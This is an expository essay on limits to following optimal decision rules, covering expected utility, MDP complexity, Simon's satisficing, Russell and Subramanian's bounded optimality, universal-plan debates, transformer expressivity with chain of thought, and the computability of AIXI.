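# When an Optimal Decision Rule Cannot Be Followed: Computational, Informational and Communication Limits on Agents

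## Decision rules, agents and the cost of working out what to do

Decision theory is the study of which choice is best for someone with given information and aims. Its central rule goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 and now underlies much of economics, statistics and artificial intelligence. The theory usually takes the options, odds and aims as inputs and identifies the best option, as if working it out took no time or memory. People, firms and machines have limited time and memory, so they often cannot finish the calculation.

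Chess is finite, so in principle a program can trace every line of play to its end, work backwards and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that such a program would choose the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time in a tournament. Claude Shannon estimated the size of the search in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), and Hsu (2025) explains the calculation in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs make 10¹²⁰ variations. At one variation per microsecond, the first move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years (the arithmetic gives nearer 10¹⁰⁶). Hsu estimates that present hardware is about 10⁸ times faster, which makes no practical difference.

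"Always play the best move" is a clear rule, but no known player can follow it within the time limit. Does it still determine what a player ought to do? If the player needs some other rule, what would make one such rule better than another?

### Agents and what they do

An agent is any physical thing considered in terms of what it takes in and what it does. An observation is what the agent takes in at one moment, and a history is the sequence of its observations so far. An action is anything the agent can do next, including doing nothing. A decision rule specifies what to do given what the agent has observed. A decision rule that covers a whole sequence of decisions is called a policy.

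Russell and Subramanian distinguish an agent's function, program and architecture. The agent function is the abstract mapping from histories to actions, whatever produces it. The agent program is the finite code that produces the mapping, and the architecture is the machine that runs the code, with its speed, memory, sensors and channels. In the chess case, "the best move, on time" is a valid agent function. The exhaustive search program produces a different function, because it outputs no move at nearly every moment of the game. A rule is implementable, roughly, when some program on the given architecture produces each action on time.

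The agent acts in an environment, which has states, changes in response to actions, and determines what the agent observes. Utility is a number assigned to each way things could go, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For a chess player it might be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The agent need not represent this number internally. Russell and Subramanian treat it as the designer's measure of how well the agent does.

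### Expected utility and Bayes' rule

An agent seldom knows what its action will lead to. The standard rule is to weight the utility U of each possible outcome s by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action a, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(s)

The best-known argument for the rule is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* presents it, the theorem concerns preferences between gambles and has three conditions. First, the agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings never run in a circle. Second, if it ranks three gambles from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Third, mixing each of two gambles with the same additional gamble, in the same proportion, does not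 reverse the preference between them. An agent whose preferences meet these conditions ranks gambles as if by expected utility, for some way of assigning utilities. The conditions constrain what the agent prefers but do not limit the work of finding the option it prefers.

The probabilities need revising as observations come in, and Bayes' rule does this. If h is a hypothesis and e is the new evidence,

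P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / Σₕ′ P(e | h′) · P(h′)

The numerator is the prior probability of h multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if h were true. The denominator adds up the same product for every hypothesis h′ under consideration.

Suppose a trader can buy a crate of fruit unopened. A sound crate earns €20, a rotten one loses €10, and one crate in three is sound. If we measure utility in money, buying is worth ⅓ × 20 − ⅔ × 10 = 0, the same as walking away. The trader then smells the crate. Four in five sound crates smell fresh, but only one in five rotten crates does. If the crate smells fresh, the probability that it is sound rises to (0.8 × ⅓) / (0.8 × ⅓ + 0.2 × ⅔) = ⅔, and buying is worth €10 on average. If it doesn't smell fresh, the probability falls to 1/9, buying would lose €6.67 on average, and the trader should leave it.

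This takes a minute on paper with two hypotheses and one clue, but 30 yes-or-no facts about the crate would combine into more than a billion hypotheses. The theory also assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The statistician Leonard Savage described a problem with this assumption in 1967, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

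### Decisions in sequence

Most interesting choices come in series, and each one changes the situation for the next. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and an expected reward R(s, a). For example, a factory machine may be sound, worn or broken, and its owner decides each morning whether to run it or repair it. The agent knows the current state and aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps. A policy here assigns an action to each state at each step. The best policy is straightforward to find. The agent works out the best action in every state at the last step, uses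 those values to find the best actions at the step before, and continues back to the first step.

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent sees an observation instead of the state. The probability of each observation depends on the agent's last action and the state that followed. For example, the owner may be unable to open the machine and only able to listen for a rattle. A policy must assign an action to each history of observations, because a rattle after ten quiet days may call for a different response from a rattle every day. With only two possible observations, there are more than a billion histories of length 30. The owner can use Bayes' rule to reduce a history to a probability for each state, called a belief state, without losing anything that matters to the choice. But there are infinitely many possible belief states, so the problem is still large.

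### Measuring the work

Any general claim about how much work a problem takes needs a fixed model of a computer. The usual model is the Turing machine, which has a finite number of internal states and reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time. A finite table determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, based on its current state and the symbol it is reading. Running time is the number of steps before the machine stops. Theorists express the worst-case running time as a function of n, the length of the problem's description.

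The dividing line in the theory lies between running times that grow as a polynomial in n, such as n³, and those that grow exponentially, such as 2ⁿ. On a machine that does a billion steps a second, the difference looks like this:

| Length of input n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

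Faster hardware helps much more when a program takes n³ steps on an input of length n than when it takes 2ⁿ steps. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster can handle inputs ten times as long in the first case, but only about ten symbols longer in the second. This is why theorists call a problem tractable if some program solves it in polynomial time. The label is only a rough guide, because a program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is too slow to be useful, and a problem that is very hard in the worst case may be easy in most cases that arise in practice.

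Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems by reduction. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a quick (polynomial-time) procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. For example, suppose A asks whether any production plan satisfies a list of constraints and earns at least €1 million, while B asks only whether any plan satisfies a list of constraints. Adding "earns at least €1 million" to the list turns an instance of A into an instance of B. A quick method for solving B therefore also solves A quickly, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is complete for a class of problems if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class.

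The complexity classes contain yes-or-no questions, such as whether an MDP has a policy with an expected total reward of at least K. Finding the best policy and its value would answer this question, so optimising is at least as hard as answering it. Later sections use five of these classes.

- P contains the problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a machine can check in polynomial time.
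- PP contains the problems that come down to whether more than half of a set of possibilities pass a test, where the test takes polynomial time for each one.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- NEXP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a machine can check in exponential time, where the proof itself may be exponentially long.

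Each class includes all the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that P and NP both differ from NEXP. Every other separation among the five, including the one between P and NP, is still a conjecture, but most specialists believe them all.

Bernstein and colleagues report that when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states, the MDP question is in P and the POMDP question is PSPACE-complete. They prove that the version with two or more agents, each acting on its own observations, is NEXP-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time method. Nobody has ruled out such a method for POMDPs, but there is none if P and PSPACE differ, as nearly everyone expects.

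### Simon and satisficing

None of this theory existed when Herbert Simon, a political scientist, economist and founder of artificial intelligence, put the question in its modern form in two papers of 1955 and 1956. The first, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, begins by setting out that the economists' ideal chooser must attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the payoffs consistently, and know what each option will lead to, or at least the probabilities. Simon objected that there was no evidence that people perform these computations, or could perform them, in choices of any complexity. He proposed to treat the chooser's own limits as constraints on the problem, alongside the facts of the outside world.

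Simon's alternative starts by sorting payoffs into good enough and not good enough. The chooser sets a threshold, called an aspiration level, and examines options one at a time until one meets it. Simon called this satisficing. The aspiration level rises if good options are easy to find and falls if they aren't, so the chooser eventually finds an acceptable one. In chess, this means looking for a good move instead of the best one. Simon tried it on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each player allowed about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100. Two positions analysed by hand are thin evidence, and Simon said that the saving depends on the game, because the player has to be able to recognise a clearly won position on sight.

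Simon's other example is the sale of a house, in which offers arrive day by day and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller has to decide the lowest price to accept, because a better offer may never come. This answers an obvious objection to satisficing, that a seller content with $15,000 would still rather have $25,000. Simon showed that the optimal acceptance price each day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offer and choosing optimally from then on. Suppose one offer comes each day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the house must be sold by the third day. The last day's offer averages $15,000, so that is the acceptance price on day two. A seller who reaches day two can then expect $16,000 on average, so on day one the seller should accept only $18,000.

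The calculation is easy because the example supplies the probability of every future offer, which an ordinary seller does not know. Simon's seller starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers, without calculating probabilities.

The 1956 paper shifted attention to the environment, arguing that an environment can have features that let a very simple method of choice do well. It concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimise.

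One could reply that the satisficer is optimising once the time and effort of searching and thinking are counted. I. J. Good later called maximising expected utility with these included "type II" rationality. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) objected that this makes the chooser's task harder, because they would have to estimate what further search would take and what it would gain in a situation that was already too complicated. That seems right about what people can do, but it leaves open whether the fuller calculation is still the correct standard for judging how well they did.

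The lecture also describes a second approach, which is to simplify the problem until its optimum can be computed. Simon and his colleagues had done this for a factory that holds stocks to smooth out swings in demand. They assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the optimal rule a linear formula that needs only the expected value of future sales. The formula is optimal for the simplified factory but at best satisfactory for the real one. Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

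Satisficing gives an agent a rule for when to stop, but no rule for setting the aspiration level, on which the quality of the result depends. Russell and Subramanian object that although researchers could calculate the best level for certain problems, Simon's work produced no general account of how a limited agent should be built. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon's early writings kept expected utility as the norm of rational choice. He did insist, in 1955, that how to act well within one's limits is a separate question from how one's choices would look when "judged from the mountain-top of a more complete model".

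## What makes a decision rule implementable

Simon wanted to treat the chooser's own limits as constraints in the decision problem. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian formalized this idea by defining the set of rules that a given machine can follow. With this definition, one can prove or refute the claim that an agent cannot follow a particular rule.

### From programs to the set Feasible(M)

Time runs in numbered steps. At each step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and performs an action aₜ. An agent function f gives an action for every possible history:

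f(o₀, o₁, …, oₜ) = aₜ

One of the available actions is the null action, which the agent outputs while it is still working on its answer.

The physical limits come in with the architecture M. At each step M takes the program l, the program's current internal state i and the latest observation o. It runs the program for that one step and returns a new internal state and an action:

M(l, i, o) = (i′, a)

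The program can execute only a finite number of instructions in each step. If it has not reached a decision by the end of a step, the action is null or repeats the previous one. M has no access to earlier observations, so anything the program needs from the past must be in its internal state.

A program l running on a machine M implements an agent function, Agent(l, M), which specifies what the program does for every possible sequence of observations. This may not be the function its programmer had in mind. For example, if a machine can multiply only one pair of digits per step, multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes at least 400 steps. The program outputs the null action during those steps and then gives the answer, so it implements "wait, then give the product". No program on this machine implements "give the product at the next step".

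Collecting the functions of all the programs that run on M gives

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that runs on M }

A rule is implementable on a machine M if it belongs to Feasible(M), the set of agent functions that programs running on M can implement. Computability is a much weaker requirement, because a rule is computable if some program eventually returns the right output. One reason Feasible(M) is smaller than the set of computable functions is that M's finite memory can hold only finitely many different programs, while there are infinitely many computable functions. Another is that a program that returns the correct action late implements a different agent function.

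The exhaustive chess program illustrates the second point. A tournament player observes the clock as well as the board, and traditionally a small flag on the clock drops when the player's time runs out. The program does not respond to the flag and keeps searching after it has lost on time. The best agent function would take the clock into account and move in time. Russell and Subramanian claim that no program on an ordinary personal computer implements that function, so the ideal rule lies outside Feasible(M) even though each of its moves is computable.

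### Five ways a rule can be within reach

"Nobody could follow that rule" can mean several things. It helps to separate five properties.

- A rule is computable if some program eventually gives the right output for every input.
- It is tractable if some program does so in polynomial time.
- An agent delivers it in time if a program on the agent's own machine produces each action when it is due, which is what membership of Feasible(M) requires.
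- It is discoverable if a designer or a learning process can actually find a program for it, whether fast or slow.
- It is usable if the agent can act on it in time, knowing that this is the rule it is applying.

A decision rule can be computable in principle but take too long to compute in practice. Suppose two warehouse robots, each seeing only its own aisle, have to follow the best joint plan. A designer can write a program that tries every plan, but Bernstein and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method exists for problems of this kind. Even a polynomial-time method can be too slow. With an input of a million symbols, a method that takes n³ steps needs about 32 years at a billion steps a second, which is too long if the answer is due tomorrow.

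The third case comes from Russell and Subramanian. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory holds 2²⁶ bits, so it can run at most 2^(2²⁶) different programs. Far fewer play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected score under tournament conditions. Russell and Subramanian call such a program bounded-optimal. The rule "play as that program plays" is in Feasible(M) by construction, but nobody knows which program it is.

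A nurse might have to give each patient the drug with the highest expected benefit. If a pharmacologist had worked out the answers and printed them as an untitled colour chart, the nurse could follow the chart and give the right drug every time without knowing the rule behind it.

| Rule | Computable | Tractable | Delivered in time | Discoverable | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best joint plan for two robots in a large warehouse | yes | no | no | yes | no |
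| n³ calculation on a million symbols, due tomorrow | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Play like the best 8-megabyte chess program | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Best drug, read off an untitled chart | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns differ in at least one row. The chess rule is tractable but cannot deliver a move in time. It counts as tractable only because the board has one size, so the running time cannot grow with the size of the problem. Conversely, an agent that only ever meets small problems can follow an intractable rule in time. Printing a title on the nurse's chart would make the rule usable without changing anything the nurse does. Whether morality requires rules to be usable in this sense is a separate question.

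### Most rules need a program as long as their table

Length is an obstacle as well as speed. A counting argument shows that most rules are too long to write down, however fast the machine runs.

Take rules that read n bits and answer yes or no. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a rule can answer each of them in two ways, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) rules. With n = 3 that makes 8 inputs and 256 rules. A program b bits long is one of at most 2ᵇ programs, and each program produces at most one rule. The fraction of rules that programs of this length can produce is therefore at most

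2ᵇ / 2^(2ⁿ) = 2^(b − 2ⁿ)

Programs of at most b bits can implement half of all yes-or-no rules on n-bit inputs only if b is at least 2ⁿ − 1. A table with one bit for each input takes 2ⁿ bits, so for most rules a program can save at most one bit over the table.

For n = 30, the table takes about a billion bits, or 134 megabytes. Programs one per cent shorter than the table can produce fewer than one in 2^(10 million) rules. The 8-megabyte computer has 2^(2²⁶) possible programs, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of the yes-or-no rules for 27 sensors, however long it runs.

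This argument applies to a rule picked at random, which is not the kind of rule agents want to follow. The rule "answer yes if more than half the bits are 1", for example, takes one line of code for any n. The argument shows that a program can be much shorter than a rule's table only if the rule has some regularity, but not whether the rules agents care about have it. Researchers in robot planning debated this question in the late 1980s.

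### The dispute over storing a response to every situation

In the mid-1980s, robot planners usually worked out a sequence of actions in advance, and the sequence failed when something unexpected happened. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed giving the planner only a goal and having it generate a "universal plan", which contains a reaction to every situation the planner could anticipate. The robot would then observe its situation, find it in the plan and carry out the matching reaction.

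Two years later, Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* that such plans would not fit into any machine. He counted electronic circuits instead of programs. A robot with n on-off sensors and a actuators has (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) possible universal plans. In a circuit with g gates, each gate has two inputs and so is one of 16 types, and each wire into a gate or actuator comes from one of the g gates or n sensors. There are therefore at most 16ᵍ · (g + n)^(2g + a) such circuits. Ginsberg set the two numbers equal, solved for g, and found that a typical plan needs on the order of 2ⁿ gates. The exact solution is somewhat smaller. With one actuator, it is about 20 million gates for 30 sensors and 15 billion for 40.

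Ginsberg also gave the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be in more than 9! (362,880) arrangements, and the plan has to cover all of them. If a baby keeps moving the first block while the robot fetches the second, a person in the robot's place might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the right choice could depend on whose baby it is. Ginsberg doubted that any compact table could capture decisions that depend on so many details, and he concluded that a robot should think before it acts instead of just looking things up.

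Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions, whereas real tasks have structure. The same argument would prove that vision is impossible, since there are far more possible images than any brain could list. To support his reply, he wrote a program called Blockhead in a day. It makes decisions with a circuit of 152 gates, connected to a simulated visual system that can place and move a few markers on the scene. To copy a model stack, Blockhead marks the bottom block, finds another block with the same letter, clears whatever is on top of it, puts it in place and moves the marker up to the next block in the model. With 45 blocks there are 45! (about 10⁵⁶) arrangements, and Chapman reports that Blockhead acts correctly in all of them.

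Ginsberg had objected that an earlier solution to the fruitcake problem worked only because its designer gave it special-purpose sensors. This objection applies less to Blockhead, because most of its visual operations are general and Chapman cites evidence for them from human vision. But the visual system was a simulation that read the blocks' positions directly from the program's data, so the count of 152 gates leaves out much of the computation. Blockhead also stores the locations of its markers, so its action depends on more than its current sensor readings. It therefore doesn't meet Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan, but it does meet Russell and Subramanian's definition of an agent program, which has an internal state.

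Schoppers defended his plans as using more memory to save time in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989). In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), he notes that N blocks allow roughly N^N states of the world, while his plans for them grow only as N³. For 45 blocks, that gives a plan size of about 91,000 for about 10⁷⁴ states. The plans are so much smaller because they use variables, so a single instruction such as "if anything is on top of block x, move it to the table" covers every choice of x.

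*On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Backstrom, 1996) proves a general limit on plans that are small (polynomial in the size of the problem's description), fast (polynomial time for each reaction) and certain to reach the goal eventually whenever it is reachable. Some planning problems have no such plan unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, collapses. Most specialists believe that the hierarchy's levels are distinct, which would mean it does not collapse. The proof encodes logical formulas as starting positions, so that the goal is reachable exactly when some assignment of true and false makes the formula true. A plan with all three properties would then give a quick test for all formulas of a given length, which specialists think is impossible. The theorem applies even to plans that no designer could ever discover.

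Giving up either small size or speed makes the problem trivial. A robot with unlimited memory can store, for every situation, the first move of a shortest route to the goal and look it up quickly. A robot with unlimited time can run a small planner that recomputes a shortest route at every step and takes its first move. Jonsson and Backstrom point out that the routes must be shortest, because a planner that accepts detours may undo and redo the same move forever.

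They also report Bart Selman's 1994 result that, even in the blocks world, the hierarchy would collapse if small plans could always use the fewest possible moves. This is consistent with Blockhead, which puts unwanted blocks on the table without trying to save moves. A compact rule can build the stack, but apparently cannot always do so in the fewest moves.

Ginsberg conceded from the start that an agent can plan for all the reasonably likely contingencies. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished plans that cover every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for some situations. He objected to the first kind, and the later theorems support his objection for the hardest problems.

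### Transformers and fixed work per step

The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, is a modern example of an architecture in Russell and Subramanian's sense. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how it works. The network passes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from the positions it can access. The last layer outputs one new token, which the network appends to the input before running again. A longer input adds positions to each layer, but the number of layers stays the same.

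Theorists compare one such pass to a circuit whose depth, the longest path from input to output, does not grow with the input. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a single pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs. The result assumes that the network's numbers have about log n bits of precision, where n is the length of the input.

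A person can work out where each of five cups in a row ends up after n shuffles by applying the shuffles one at a time. A circuit needs fewer steps if it combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 7 rounds for 128 shuffles, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of n. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with two-input gates, and most theorists believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of them. If they are right, no transformer can solve the cup problem in one pass for every n.

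A transformer can answer it easily if it first writes out the arrangement after each shuffle, because each written token gives it another pass and the text stores the intermediate results. These written steps are called a chain of thought. According to a 2026 survey, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a number of steps proportional to log n adds only a little power, while a number proportional to n is enough to do everything a finite automaton can. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites Merrill and Sabharwal's result that transformers with polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on the steps, suitable transformers can simulate any Turing machine. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) gives a hierarchy theorem for the number of steps, which shows how allowing more steps lets transformers solve more problems.

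These results describe idealised transformers. Real ones have a limited context window and fixed-precision numbers, and *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) quotes an early paper's warning that fixed-precision transformers can't simulate every Turing machine. The usual argument that written steps add power also assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which nobody has proved. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* credits Chen and colleagues (2024) with the first lower bounds for multi-layer transformers that need no such conjecture. Those bounds depend on how much information the network can carry, measured by the number of attention heads times the size of the vectors times the precision.

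In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied what a trained model can do without its chain of written steps. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach on it, and prove that a transformer whose chain has been replaced by filler, or by a restatement of the question, cannot exceed the ceiling, however it was trained. Their main test was the cup problem restricted to shuffles that amount to an even number of swaps, which leaves 60 possible arrangements. They put its ceiling at one in 60 for long inputs, the same as guessing, again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Small transformers trained to write out the running result were always right on lists of 8 to 128 shuffles, but did no better than guessing when the experimenters erased the chain. Models trained without a chain succeeded only on short lists, though those with more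 layers handled longer lists.

The same paper reports an experiment that erased the reasoning chains of openly available reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling the sentences of the chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. This shows that the models relied on what they had written. It is weaker evidence about the limits of a single pass, because nobody knows the highest accuracy a single pass could reach on these problems, and a model trained to reason in writing may do badly without its chain just because it has not practised working without one.

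For a transformer, whether a rule is in Feasible(M) can depend on how many tokens the model may produce before answering. If the model must give the final arrangement of the cups as the very next token, it probably cannot follow the rule for long lists, but it can if it is allowed n tokens of working first. Theorems of this kind prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

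### Behaving as if one had done the calculation

A fielder catches a high ball without solving equations of motion. One simple method is to watch the falling ball and run so that the angle of gaze stays the same, which brings the fielder to the right place. An onlooker could still say that the fielder runs as if he had calculated where the ball would land. If agents can do what a rule requires without calculating, why should it matter that the calculation is hard?

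The definition of Feasible(M) already accommodates part of this objection. It requires only that some program produce the right actions, so the fielder's trick counts. But predicting where a ball will land is an easy calculation for a computer, so the example only shows an agent replacing one quick method with a simpler one. The objection needs an example in which the rule itself is intractable.

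Many psychologists explain perception, reasoning or memory by working out the best response to each input. Computing the resulting rule is often NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, so no polynomial-time method can do it if P and NP differ. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford replied that this is not a problem, because people can behave as if they had calculated the optimum without actually calculating it, just as birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018) examined what "as if" could mean here and argued that no interpretation avoids the problem.

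Van Rooij and colleagues mainly argue that intractability is a property of the rule, the pairing of inputs with outputs, rather than of any particular way of computing it. A proof that no quick method exists therefore also applies to unconscious processing and networks of neurons, since both are ways of computing. Some writers have claimed that physical systems such as soap films or folding proteins solve NP-hard problems quickly, but van Rooij and colleagues report that none of these claims has held up.

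Van Rooij and colleagues accept that evolution or learning would avoid the problem if it had computed the answers in advance and stored them. They think this implausible for most mental abilities, because people can understand an unlimited number of sentences they have never met before. The table argument also supports their view, since the stored answers would have to fit into a brain.

If people use a quick rule of thumb that usually gives the same answer as the ideal rule, it must go wrong on infinitely many inputs. If it went wrong on only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would produce a quick, exact method, which the proof rules out. So a psychologist who says that people follow both the ideal rule and the rule of thumb makes incompatible predictions about those inputs. Approximation doesn't automatically help either, because many intractable rules are also intractable to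 approximate.

If P and NP differ, the reply refutes the claim that a quick procedure could match an intractable rule on every input. But an agent meets only finitely many inputs, and all of the procedure's infinitely many errors might occur on inputs longer than any the agent will ever see. Proofs of NP-hardness concern how the work grows as inputs get longer and don't establish how hard the inputs of any particular length are. A defender of "as if" can therefore make the weaker claim that people match the ideal rule in the situations that normally come up.

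van Rooij and colleagues accept this version, on the condition that someone identifies what makes the normal situations easy. Often some feature of the problem stays small in practice. If a method takes 2ᵏ · n steps, where k is the number of causes that interact, then an input of length 1,000 with k = 10 takes about a million steps, while the same input with k = 1,000 is hopeless. An agent that uses this method follows a restricted rule, which agrees with the ideal one as long as k is small. They compare it to a bird that flies well in ordinary weather and fails in a violent storm. Someone who has only watched the bird on calm days can't tell whether it follows the ideal rule or the restricted one.

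## Rules that no program can compute

An agent can still follow an intractable rule when its inputs are small. But decision theorists have also proposed some rules that an agent cannot follow even on small inputs, because no program can compute them, however much time and memory it has.

The standard example of something no program can do is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. The problem is to determine from any program's code whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H always got this right. By a standard trick, a program can contain a copy of its own code, so we can write a program d that runs H on d. If H outputs "stops", d goes into an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs forever", d stops. Either way H is wrong about d, so H cannot exist. A yes-or-no problem that no program solves correctly in every case is called undecidable.

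A program can solve the halting problem in a weaker sense. It starts with the guess that another program "runs forever", runs that program, and switches its guess to "stops" if the other program stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up correct, but as long as it is "runs forever", nobody can be sure it is final. A rule is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on (or gets ever closer to) the right answer. Some questions aren't even limit computable, such as whether a program stops on every possible input.

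### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined an agent called AIXI, which is meant to do well in any environment that a computer could simulate. At each step t it performs an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. If the last step is m, AIXI's action is

aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} max_{aₜ₊₁} Σ_{eₜ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

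where

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q that output e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program q is a hypothesis about how the environment works, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple hypotheses count for more. The weights don't add up to 1, but rescaling them would not change which action is best. A program that would have produced different percepts from the ones AIXI has received drops out of the sum, which has the same effect as Bayes' rule. The bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating max and Σ signs work backwards from the last step, as in a Markov decision process, taking the best action at each step and averaging over the percepts that might follow. The argmax then picks the action with the highest total.

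With a fixed last step and finitely many possible percepts, the max and Σ signs range over finitely many cases. The incomputable part is ξ, which is a sum over infinitely many programs. A program that has run for a year without producing the next percept may produce it tomorrow or never. A computer could run all the programs in parallel and add each one's weight when it produces the percept. The running total would climb towards ξ, but no program can compute in general how far it still is from ξ.

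Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can find the best action, even by a method that avoids computing ξ. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's policy. Another program could then simulate that policy and act as an environment that gives reward 0 while the agent follows it and reward 1 at every step after the agent first departs from it. In this environment, AIXI would gradually come to expect almost no reward from following the policy. But the environment is one of the hypotheses in ξ, with some positive initial weight w, and AIXI's percepts always fit it. Departing from the policy is therefore always worth at least w. Eventually this exceeds the reward AIXI expects from following the policy, so the formula requires AIXI to depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program computed AIXI's policy.

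Leike and Hutter also measure how far from computable AIXI is, and find that it depends on two details. The first is how the agent handles ties. Two actions may have exactly the same expected value, and ever closer approximations never establish that two numbers are equal. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem. The second is how AIXI values worlds that end, which are represented by programs that stop producing percepts. When there is no last step and later rewards are discounted to keep the total finite, Hutter's original definition counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while another gives 0.01 followed by zero reward forever, the original AIXI chooses the second. Leike and Hutter redefine value so that rewards received before the world ends also count.

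| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within a small margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Last step m, supplied as an input | not computable | limit computable |
| No last step, original definition | not limit computable | not limit computable |
| No last step, revised definition | not computable | limit computable |

The negative results in the middle row hold for some choices of the universal machine that runs the programs q. For some choices, the two limit-computable versions are also uncomputable.

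Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise an ordinary machine cannot approach it. This condition is reasonable but weak. A program for a limit-computable rule always has some action ready, but there is no way to know how good that action is or how much longer the program would have to run. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a limit-computable agent whose average shortfall from the optimum vanishes over time in every environment in the class, but this agent has the same limitation.

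If AIXI's designer knew which environment AIXI was in, and knew that this environment would never end, a program could compute a near-optimal policy. So, at least when later rewards count for less, the obstacle to computing near-optimal behaviour is that AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment.

Hutter also described a computable version, AIXItl, which limits computing time per step to t and program length to l bits. It considers every program within the length limit that outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will obtain. Since a program could output an inflated estimate, AIXItl admits only programs that have a proof, up to some maximum length, that they never overestimate. At each step it runs every admitted program for at most time t and performs the action of the one with the highest estimate. Judged by these estimates, it does at least as well as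 any program within the limits that has such a proof.

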